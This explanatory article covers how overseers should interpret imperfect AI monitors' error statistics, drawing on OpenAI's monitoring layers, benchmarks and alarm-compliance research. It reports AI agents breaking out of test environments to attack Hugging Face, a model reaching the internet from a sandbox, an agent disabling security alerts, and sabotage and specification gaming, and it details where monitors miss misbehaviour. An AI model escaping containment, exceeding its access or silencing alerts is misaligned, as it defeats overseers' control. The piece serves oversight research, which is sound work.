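# How people use imperfect AI monitors, and how to show them the monitors' error statistics

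## What an AI monitor reports and what its overseer has to decide

An AI monitor is an automatic system that flags or blocks suspect behaviour by an AI model, or suspect requests from its users, so that a person can look at the case. Companies need monitors because no one can read everything produced by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of 10,000 lines of complex code, which no person can realistically check. A monitor can check all of it, but it flags some harmless work and misses some misbehaviour. Its overseers, the people who see its output and decide what to do, have to judge how far to rely on it, and their judgement depends heavily on what they have been told about its mistakes.

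### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI runs one such monitor. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automatic layers, numbered 0 to 3, with a human response behind them. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and pick out worrying patterns. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI has tuned the probes to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms as a result. Whatever they flag goes to layer 1, a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If layer 1 finds something suspicious, an investigating agent (layer 2) reconstructs what happened and can write and run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, layer 3 then compares the transcript with network logs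 and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

Some traffic skips the probes and starts at layer 1. This traffic comes from the staff's use of Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and from reinforcement learning runs of the most advanced models (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards).

High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of being raised. In September 2026, a model in a live training run found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have had no internet access. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

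Those times apply only where OpenAI has turned on paging, meaning that an alert calls someone on duty. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that false alarms prevent the company from paging round the clock for everything. Only frontier training has paging at night. Internal Codex traffic has no paging, and other traffic has it only during working hours. OpenAI also gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders cannot work out how much the system misses.

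The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows what is at stake when people decide how to respond to warnings about AI. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an unusually automated attack on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 agents took part, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed agents on the open internet in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to agents, but the on-call staff decided that the test need not stop, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke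 out*. OpenAI wrote afterwards that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had not been running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on those tests. When it later replayed the recorded behaviour with its expanded system in place, the security team got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of it.

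### The four outcomes

OpenAI does not publish its rates, so this example uses an invented monitor. It reads 100,000 agent transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did), 100 of which contain misbehaviour. Each transcript has one of four possible outcomes, depending on whether it contains misbehaviour and whether the monitor flags it.

| | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
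| **Flag** | 90 hits | 999 false alarms | 1,089 flags |
| **Silence** | 10 misses | 98,901 correct rejections | 98,911 silences |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

All the usual error statistics are fractions of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | share of all cases that are truly bad | 100 / 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Hit rate (sensitivity, recall) | share of bad cases that the monitor flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
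| False alarm rate | share of harmless cases that the monitor flags | 999 / 99,900 | 1% |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (precision) | share of flags that are right | 90 / 1,089 | 8.3% |
| Negative predictive value, NPV | share of silences that are right | 98,901 / 98,911 | 99.99% |
| Overall accuracy | share of all cases that the monitor gets right | 98,991 / 100,000 | 98.99% |

The hit rate and the false alarm rate run down the columns of the first table. They start from the truth about a transcript and give the chance of a flag. An overseer is never in that position. The overseer sees a flag, or sees nothing, and wants to know the truth, which means reading along the rows, and the rows give PPV and NPV. (Both also shift when misbehaviour becomes rarer or more common, even if the monitor itself stays the same.)

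The false alarm rate is especially easy to misread. The monitor flags 1% of harmless transcripts, but 999 of its 1,089 flags are wrong, or about eleven in every twelve. A person could mistake the 1% for the share of flags that are wrong. The two figures differ because the first divides the 999 false alarms by all the harmless transcripts, and the second divides them by all the flags.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. A monitor that never raised a flag would miss every harmful transcript, yet its accuracy would be 99.9%, higher than the invented monitor's 98.99%, because it would get all 99,900 harmless transcripts right.

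All four cells are known for the invented monitor, but in real use people usually learn only about hits and false alarms, because they check the flagged transcripts and not the unflagged ones, where the misses are. The standard remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged transcripts. OpenAI does a version of this by sending on a random 5% of the traffic that its probes leave unflagged, because, as Diario TI explains, it is still assessing whether the probes pick up unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Such a sample needs a lot of traffic to be likely to include rare misses. Five per cent of the invented monitor's unflagged transcripts is about 4,946, which would contain half a miss on average. About six in ten such samples would contain no misses, and an incautious reader might conclude that the monitor had missed nothing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, says more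 generally that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

### Scores, thresholds and d'

Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research and was taken up by psychologists in the 1950s, describes where such errors come from. Most monitors give each case a score for how suspect it looks and flag the cases that score above a threshold someone has chosen.

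On a graph of the monitor's scores, the harmless transcripts form a hump, with most scores low and a few high, and the bad transcripts form a second hump further to the right. The humps overlap because some harmless work looks bad and some misbehaviour looks ordinary. For example, an agent that deletes files at its user's request leaves much the same trace as one that deletes them to hide something. The threshold is a vertical line on this graph. The hit rate is the fraction of the bad hump to the right of the line, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of the harmless hump to the right of it. Because the humps overlap, any threshold will miss some bad transcripts, flag some harmless ones, or both.

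The distance between the humps measures how well the monitor tells bad cases from harmless ones. Suppose that both humps are bell curves of the same width, and measure scores in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle of the harmless curve. Only 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its middle, so a false alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33. For 90% of the bad transcripts to score above the threshold, the middle of their curve has to lie another 1.28 to the right. The two middles are therefore 2.33 + 1.28 = 3.61 apart. This distance is d' (pronounced d-prime), and the general formula is

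d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Here z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.01) is −2.33, which gives about 3.6 again.

A d' of 0 means the monitor cannot tell the two kinds of transcript apart. A monitor with a d' of 1 and the same false alarm rate of 1% would catch only 9 of the 100 bad cases. The invented monitor's d' of 3.6 is therefore high, and it is a good monitor even though 11 out of 12 of its flags are wrong.

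Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other without changing d'. Lowering it to 1.28 lets the monitor catch 99 of the 100 bad transcripts, but it then also flags 10% of the harmless ones, or 9,990. That is nine more hits and 8,991 more false alarms than before. Raising it to 3.61 leaves only about 15 false alarms, but the monitor then misses 50 bad transcripts. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how many flags people have time to check. OpenAI can use a low threshold on its probes because later automated layers remove many of the false alarms, but an alert that wakes someone up needs a higher one.

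Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a monitor with a higher d', and more detections alone don't prove that a monitor has one. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, but conceded that part of the advantage came from a monitoring prompt it had optimised for Sol. Sol may well have a higher d', but a lower threshold would also produce more detections, and only the false alarm rates could show which explains the result.

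The theory assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores can have curves of unequal width or long tails, and then a d' calculated at one threshold poorly predicts the errors at another, especially at extreme thresholds. It is safer to count hits and false alarms at the new threshold before changing a real monitor's setting. The theory also applies to people. A reviewer who checks flags has their own d' and their own threshold, which may be low or high (with a high threshold, they dismiss nearly everything).

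### After a flag and during silence

An overseer has to decide what to do when the monitor raises a flag and what to do when it doesn't. Acting on a flag is compliance, and taking no precaution while the monitor is silent is reliance on silence. They need separate names because a person can do either without the other. For example, one overseer may investigate every flag and still read a few unflagged transcripts each week, while another may dismiss flags without investigating them and never read unflagged transcripts.

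The two decisions also rest on different evidence. Suppose that checking a transcript takes ten minutes. A reviewer who checks the invented monitor's flags finds a real case for every two hours of work, but would need about 1,650 hours per case when reading unflagged transcripts at random. Even with a PPV of only 8.3%, a flag raises the chance of misbehaviour from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, which is ample reason to look when the possible harm is large.

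For the first decision, the overseer has to judge how much the flagged activity matters as well as whether the flag is right. On 27 June the responders at OpenAI correctly established that agents were behind the suspicious activity but, with hindsight, misjudged how much it mattered. A rule can leave less of this judgement to the person on duty. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that responders at OpenAI had to pause the activity unless they could conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that pauses the activity when nobody dismisses a critical alert in that time, which may be an automatic version of the same rule. At a PPV of 8.3%, such a rule would mostly halt harmless work unless people could clear false alarms quickly. It is less disruptive when the earlier layers have already removed most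 false alarms.

When the monitor raises no alarm, reading transcripts is only one possible precaution, and often a poor one. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it believes that frontier training should run without live internet access. This precaution protects against every miss without anyone having to find it.

An overseer also needs to know whether the monitor was working at all. The NPV of 99.99% covers only transcripts that the monitor has read. In July OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests in question, so the lack of alerts carried no information. Alerts can also fail to reach a person. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to them too. Whether the monitor is off or the alert is lost, the person on duty sees no alert, just as with a harmless transcript.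 OpenAI wrote that by November 2026 it was monitoring its frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. In the remaining settings, there is no monitor to raise an alert.

Appropriate reliance means following the monitor when that leads to better decisions and overruling it when it does not. An overseer can meet this standard for compliance but fail it for reliance on silence, or the reverse.

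### Who the overseers are

Incident responders, such as OpenAI's security and training teams, see an alert only after several automatic layers have passed it on. They have minutes to act, but they can examine the evidence and stop a run. The relevant PPV for them is that of the alerts they receive, which should be well above the PPV of the first probes in the chain.

Other people oversee flags in bulk, and those who manage a training run may never open a case. OpenAI, for example, tracks flags across training steps and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause the run. A count of flags is a crude measure for this purpose. If misbehaviour in the invented monitor's traffic doubled from 100 cases to 200, the flags would rise by only 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178, because most of them are false alarms.

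Reviewers of filtered content check what a safety filter has held back and decide whether to release it. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes such filters at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like OpenAI's internal system, they run probes first and pass suspect cases to a language model. They look for dangerous requests from users, for instance about biological weapons or cyberattacks, whereas OpenAI's system looks for misbehaving agents. A false alarm usually means that someone with a legitimate question got no answer. Reviewers don't see the filter's misses unless someone adds a sample of what it let through.

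The last group, users who supervise an agent on their own computer, is the largest and the least prepared. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its monitor for agent sessions can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. NDTV Profit reports that in the external version of the October system, flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers, although business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Users know best what they asked the agent to do, but they see one flag at a time and have little chance to learn from experience how often flags are correct. At the invented monitor's PPV, a user who gets one flag a month will wait about a year, on average, for a correct one.

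## Working out what a flag or a silence means in real use

The invented monitor's PPV of 8.3% comes from a complete table. Someone who runs a real monitor usually has only a hit rate and a false alarm rate from a test. They can use Bayes' theorem to work out what a flag means in their own traffic, but they also need the base rate, which is often the hardest of the three numbers to get.

### From error rates to PPV and NPV

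Write p for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate. Bad transcripts make up a share p of the traffic and the monitor flags a share h of them, so flagged bad transcripts are p × h of everything it reads. In the same way, flagged harmless transcripts are (1 − p) × f. PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

For the invented monitor, ph is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 and (1 − p)f is 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999, so PPV is 0.0009 / 0.01089, or 8.3%. The same reasoning for silences gives

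NPV = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)]

The theorem is easier to use with odds. The base rate sets the odds of misbehaviour at 1 to 999 before the monitor reads a transcript. A flag multiplies these odds by h/f, which is 90 here, so they become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. A silence multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f), which is about 0.1, so they become about 1 to 9,890. Both multipliers depend only on the monitor's error rates.

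The next table keeps the invented monitor's error rates and its 100,000 transcripts, and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | PPV | Misses | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 5,000 | 90.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 100 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 10 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 | 99.999% |

In the last three rows nearly all the traffic is harmless, so the number of false alarms hardly moves while the hits shrink tenfold from row to row. The same monitor can therefore be right about half the time in one company and less than 1% of the time in another. (People often get this wrong even when they have all three numbers, which a later section takes up.)

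For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, there must be as many hits as false alarms. With 90 hits, that means 90 false alarms among 99,900 harmless transcripts, a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one eleventh of the present rate. Catching all 100 bad transcripts without reducing false alarms would raise PPV only to 9.1%. Raising the threshold could make half the flags right, but if the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, the monitor would then catch only about 66 of the 100. To keep all 90 hits, it would need a d' of 4.4 instead of 3.6. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) contains nearly the same calculation for defences against AI impersonation. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with only 0.1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4% at this base rate.

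### Why a benchmark's precision does not carry over

A benchmark needs enough bad cases to measure how often a monitor catches them, so its designers include far more than real traffic contains. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 3,010 samples. It pairs each of 1,505 misbehaving responses with a harmless response to the same task, so the base rate of misbehavior is exactly 1 in 2. The samples cover safety and permission violations, sycophancy (here, mostly cases where a model drops a correct answer because a cue suggests a wrong one) and specification gaming, which means exploiting a loophole in the task.

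Yang and colleagues gave these samples to 22 language models acting as monitors. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false alarm rates varied about as widely. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). Changing the prompt also traded one kind of error for the other, much as moving a threshold does. Asking the monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts lowered the miss rate on safety violations but sharply raised the false alarm rate, and adding worked examples to the prompt often had a similar effect.

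The benchmark sensibly reports the miss rate and the false alarm rate, neither of which depends on the base rate. For one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, both rates are available for each kind of task. The last two columns below show the results of applying Bayes' theorem to them.

| Task | Miss rate | False alarm rate | PPV at 1 in 2 | PPV at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, code | 59% | 29% | 59% | 0.14% |
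| Safety violations, questions | 17% | 51% | 62% | 0.16% |
| Sycophancy, questions | 54% | 5% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | 62% | 6% | 86% | 0.6% |
| Specification gaming, code | 49% | 35% | 59% | 0.15% |
| Specification gaming, questions | 33% | 11% | 86% | 0.6% |

A precision of 90% on the benchmark would fall below 1% in traffic where one case in a thousand is bad. Precision drops like this whenever bad cases are much more common in the test set than in real use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), detectors of failed agent runs had a precision of 97% to 99% on a test set where 87% of runs had failed. One detector caught 63% of failures with a false alarm rate of 10%, and the paper calculates that its precision would drop to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes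 the same objection to F1, a popular score that combines precision with the hit rate, because a monitor's F1 on a benchmark is a poor guide to how it will do in deployment.

Another popular score, AUROC, does not depend on the base rate. It is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. But a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports one detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% were.

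Substituting your own base rate is often not enough to apply a benchmark's results to real use, because the hit rate and false alarm rate depend on which bad and harmless cases are in the test. Several detectors in the hijacking study flagged harmless runs more often when those runs resembled attacks, so the mix of harmless cases affected precision as much as the base rate did. Many of the harmless samples in AutoMonitor-Bench are good responses to prompts designed to elicit misbehavior, so ordinary work might produce fewer false alarms.

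The bad cases have the same problem. Yang and colleagues used planted cues to induce specification gaming, because in natural failures it is hard to tell whether a model was gaming the task or was just incompetent. They acknowledge that this puts verifiability ahead of naturalness. After they trained the Qwen model on examples of insecure code, it missed practically none of the safety violations in test code, and its false alarm rate there fell to 3%. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. A monitor's hit rate on the kinds of misbehaviour it was tested on can therefore be very different from its hit rate on a new kind.

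### Estimating the rates from live traffic

It is therefore better to measure the monitor on the traffic it actually reads. The evaluator must first choose whether to count actions, transcripts or users. Suppose that a user produces 50 harmless transcripts a month and that the invented monitor's errors are independent. With a false alarm rate of 1% per transcript, about 40% of such users would get at least one false flag each month. If the 1% applied to single actions instead, 87% of harmless transcripts with 200 actions would contain at least one false flag. Mixing units also distorts PPV. If one incident sets off flags on 20 actions, counting it as 20 hits makes the monitor look better than it is.

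The people who label cases also need a written definition of a false alarm. For example, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and counts blocked requests in the margin as false positives. In September 2026, writing about the successor model Fable 5.1, Anthropic described false positives as uses that the filter "is not intended to block", which could leave out the margin. Refusing a harmless question in the margin could therefore count as an error under the first definition and as correct operation under the second.

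**Labelling flags.** Once the unit and the definition are settled, the next step is to have people decide which flags in a random sample are right. The share that are right estimates PPV without needing a base rate. At ten minutes each, labelling all 1,089 of the invented monitor's flags would take about 180 hours, and labelling 200 would take about 33. If 17 of the 200 are right, the estimate is 8.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 13%. The sample has to be random because reviewers who label the most alarming flags first will get too high a figure.

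The same labels give a close estimate of the false alarm rate. If about 92% of 1,089 flags are wrong, there were about 1,000 false alarms. Almost all of the 100,000 transcripts are harmless, so the false alarm rate is about 1%. When bad cases are rare, the share of traffic that the monitor flags is a good upper limit on this rate, even without labels.

All of this assumes that the labels are right. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people audited transcripts of research work and estimated the probability that each assignment had been sabotaged. If we count an estimate of 50% or more as a flag, they flagged 30 of the 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of the 49 harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of assignments were sabotaged, 1.6% of flags would be right. We would learn little about a monitor from labels with error rates like these.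 For hard cases, it helps to have two people label independently and to record how often they disagree, though they may both make the same mistakes.

**Looking for misses.** Reviewers can't work out the hit rate from flags alone, because the misses are among the silences. The invented monitor has 10 misses among 98,911 silences, and a random audit of 1,000 silences would find none of them about 90% of the time. An audit of a monitor with no misses would always find none, so a clean audit is only weak evidence that a monitor misses nothing.

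When an audit of silences finds no misses, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the share of silences that are misses. If that share is r, the probability of finding none among n audited silences is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so an audit that finds none gives 95% confidence that the true share is below 3/n. For 1,000 audited silences, the limit is 0.3%, or 297 of the monitor's 98,911 silences. With 90 hits and up to 297 misses, the hit rate could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. If auditors found no misses in a 5% sample like the one OpenAI takes (4,946 silences here), the limit would fall to 60 misses and the worst-case hit rate would rise to 60%. Ruling out more than 10 misses would require auditing nearly 30,000 silences. These limits assume that the auditors recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only half, the limits double.

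The rule also applies to false alarms. When the sabotage study counted only probabilities of 90% or more, the auditors flagged 2 of the 55 sabotaged assignments and none of the 49 harmless ones. Precision in this sample was perfect, but the false alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged, PPV could be anything from under 1% to 100%, so the paper rightly doesn't extrapolate perfect precision to real use.

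**Sampling by score.** Most transcripts in a random audit have very low scores. If the monitor's scores carry information, most misses should instead lie just below the threshold, so auditors can sample more heavily there. In the bell-curve version of the invented monitor, the band between scores of 1.28 and 2.33 (the threshold) contains 9 of the 10 misses but only about 9,000 of the silences. An audit of 1,000 transcripts from this band finds at least one miss about two times in three, compared with one time in ten for a random audit of the same size. Auditors have to scale up the misses they find separately for each band, so one miss in a sample of 1,000 from this band gives an estimate of nine in the whole band.

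The low scores still need some checking. A kind of misbehaviour that the monitor can't detect will score as low as harmless work, and sampling near the threshold will never find it. A small random sample can't rule it out either. If 200 transcripts drawn at random from the roughly 90,000 below 1.28 were all clean, the 90,000 could still contain more than 1,300 misses. A second monitor of a different design can pick out other unflagged transcripts to read. Testers can also plant transcripts with known misbehaviour and count how many the monitor flags, but that hit rate covers only the kinds of misbehaviour they thought of.

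Once there is a usable hit rate, it can be used to calculate the base rate. Labelling the flags finds about 90 real cases, so a hit rate of 90% means there were about 100 bad cases in 100,000. If the hit rate could be as low as 23%, there could have been nearly 400. Estimating the base rate from the flag rate instead is unsafe, because most flags are false alarms. Someone who believed that the invented monitor's false alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1% would conclude that misbehaviour was twice as common as it is.

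### OpenAI's figures on its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from monitoring the coding agents its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and gave suspicious ones a category and a severity. Over five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work, much like the invented monitor's transcripts). No real conversation reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misbehaviour.

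These figures do show that moderate alerts are rare. Even on a low reading of ten million trajectories, there was only one such alert for every 10,000. If every alert was wrong, the false alarm rate at that severity would still be only about 0.01%. That is about a hundredth of the invented monitor's rate, and it explains how people could investigate the alerts. This comparison treats each conversation as one trajectory. If a conversation contains several, the rate per conversation is higher.

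PPV can't be calculated from these figures, because they don't show how many of the alerts were correct. Anyone calculating it would also have to remove the red-teaming cases first, since they make misbehaviour look more common than it is. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming and were all correct, and 100 of the other 400 were correct. PPV would be 70% with the red-teaming cases and 25% without them, and only the 25% would describe alerts about ordinary work.

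The zero at the highest severity can be misread in a similar way. If ten million trajectories produced no such alert, the rule of three puts the alert rate below 3 in ten million. This limits how often the worst misbehaviour occurred only if the monitor would have recognised it. If the monitor caught one such case in a hundred, up to 300 could have occurred undetected.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. A monitor that missed what ordinary users noticed would be a poor one, but this result doesn't measure the miss rate. Employees can report only what they see, and misbehaviour that a person notices in passing is probably also easy for a monitor to detect. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 of them conspicuous and 60 buried in long tool outputs, and employees reported 15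 of the conspicuous ones. If the monitor flagged all 40 conspicuous incidents and 20 of the buried ones, it would catch every reported case and still miss 40% of all incidents. The unreported incidents that OpenAI's monitor found suggest that employees saw only part of what happened.

The number of reports matters too. If the monitor caught all of thirty reported incidents, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, even among the kinds of incident that employees notice. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming. Its latest monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company noted that the test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

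### A filter with a published refusal rate

Anthropic has published a more precise figure for one of its safety filters, which blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow deployment in which the filter processed live user traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated queries ended in a flag.

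The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false alarm rate. The two are close if harmful queries are rare. Out of a million queries, the filter flags 500. If all 500 are harmless, the false alarm rate is 0.05%, and if 100 of them are harmful, it is 0.04%. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the false alarm rate. But PPV is 0% in the first case and 20% in the second, and someone would have to label the flagged queries to find out which is closer. The hit rate on live traffic, meaning the share of harmful requests that the filter stops, is also unknown. Cunningham and colleagues instead measured robustness by how many serious vulnerabilities testers found per thousand attempts, which is useful for comparing filters.

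Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first-generation filter. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because 0.05% is the share of queries refused, while 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations when the filter was added. The older figure also has a lot of sampling error. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured it on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic's accompanying post says the difference was not statistically significant. The 2026 paper also compares production refusal rates, and there the drop is about a third, from 0.073% for the last-generation system to 0.05%. An intermediate version without the probe refused even less, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computing power.

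### When the base rate is unknown or changing

Often nobody knows the base rate within a factor of ten. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates and stating the base rate behind each value. For the invented monitor, one could write: "If between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 transcripts contain misbehaviour, between 1% and 48% of flags are right." This range is awkwardly wide, but a single figure from the middle would hide the guess about the base rate. Labelling flags narrows the range quickly. The sample of 200 above gave 5% to 13% without any assumption about the base rate. With such a sample, the assumed range of base rates is needed mainly to predict what will happen in new traffic.

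A single PPV can also average over very different situations. Suppose that 80 of the invented monitor's 100 bad cases occur in the 10,000 transcripts where the agent had internet access, and the other 20 occur in the 90,000 where it did not. With the same error rates in both groups, 42% of the flags in the first group are right and 2% in the second. A reviewer who knows only the overall PPV of 8.3% will take flags in the first group too lightly. It therefore makes sense to report PPV separately for groups whose base rates clearly differ, provided that each group has enough labelled flags. It may also make sense to run some checks only at risky points, where a flag is more likely to be right.

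Error rates also go out of date when a monitor changes. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained filter in August 2026 reduced by about 85% the number of times that the system switched users to a less capable model over a biology query. Any false alarm rate measured before that update no longer applied. An update can also increase false alarms. A filter that the company added in June to block a newly found bypass flagged harmless coding requests more often. An error rate should therefore be reported with the version of the monitor, the model it watches and the dates of the traffic.

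A monitor's PPV can change with its traffic, even if its error rates stay the same. If misbehaviour doubled to 200 cases in 100,000, the invented monitor's PPV would rise from 8.3% to 15.3%. Labelling 200 random flags each month would show such a change, but it could take two or three months to tell it from chance. To find the cause, one can rerun the monitor on an old set of labelled transcripts. If it makes the same mistakes as before, the traffic has changed, and the next step is to check whether there are more bad cases or a new kind of harmless work that sets off false alarms.

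## Predicting how overseers react to false alarms and misses

Overseers usually learn how good a monitor is by using it. They open flagged cases, find that most are harmless, and occasionally hear of a case the monitor missed. Psychologists have long studied how people respond to such experience, mostly with alarms in simulated cockpits and factories. From their results, we can predict fairly well how overseers will respond when a monitor flags a case, and less well how they will respond when it doesn't.

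Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, set out the standard theory in the early 2000s. Under this theory, compliance with flags should depend on PPV, the share of flags that are right, and reliance on silence should depend on NPV, the share of silences that are right. If the invented monitor raised twice as many false alarms, its PPV would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%, but its NPV would stay at 99.99%. If Meyer is right, overseers would then respond to fewer flags, or respond more slowly, but would rely on silence as much as before.

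### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a drop in compliance after many false alarms. Getty and colleagues measured it in 1995 through response times. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that most responses in their study were quick when PPV was 39% or higher but clearly slower when it was 25%. Most responses were therefore still quick when 61% of alarms were false.

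Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in which 256 students played operators of a chemical plant. The students did arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. When a red light came on, they could send the container for rework or let it pass. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, but the base rate of faulty containers varied across five groups from 5% to 81%, which produced PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Everyone practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the true counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, so the results show how people respond to experience and stated statistics together.

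Participants learned the PPV reasonably well from practice alone. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey found that estimates made after practice rose with the true PPV, but were too low at 70% and 90% and too high at 10%. This finding apparently describes the 56 students in the first experiment. Reviewers of a monitor with a PPV of 8.3% may likewise think its flags are correct more often than they are.

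In the first experiment, students could not check whether an alarm was right. At PPVs of 70% and 90%, 16 of 21 students acted on nearly every alarm. At 50% or less, 16 of 35 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, and another 16 acted on some alarms and ignored others. Ignoring alarms was often sensible, because a missed fault and a needless rework lost a student the same number of points, so with a PPV below 50%, a student made the most correct decisions by ignoring every alarm. Ignoring alarms is dangerous when a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm, as serious misbehaviour by an AI agent might.

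### Probability matching

The behavior of the students who mixed their responses is harder to justify. In probability matching, a person acts on about the share of alarms they believe to be right, for instance 30% of alarms when PPV is 30%. Manzey and colleagues report that, in a 1995 study by Bliss and colleagues, most participants did roughly this at PPVs of 25%, 50% and 75%.

Matching does badly because the person has no way to pick out the true alarms, so the ones they act on are no more likely to be right than the ones they ignore. If PPV is q and a person acts on a random share r of the alarms, the share of correct decisions is

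rq + (1 − r)(1 − q).

This is a straight line when plotted against r, so it is highest at one end, where the person either ignores every alarm or acts on every one. The line is flat only when q is 50%. Exact matching means setting r equal to q, which gives q² + (1 − q)². The last column below shows what the students who mixed their responses did.

| PPV | Best consistent policy | Correct under that policy | Correct under exact matching | Alarms acted on by students who mixed |
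|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ignore all | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| 30% | ignore all | 70% | 58% | 47% |
| 50% | either | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 70% | act on all | 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 90% | act on all | 90% | 82% | nobody mixed |

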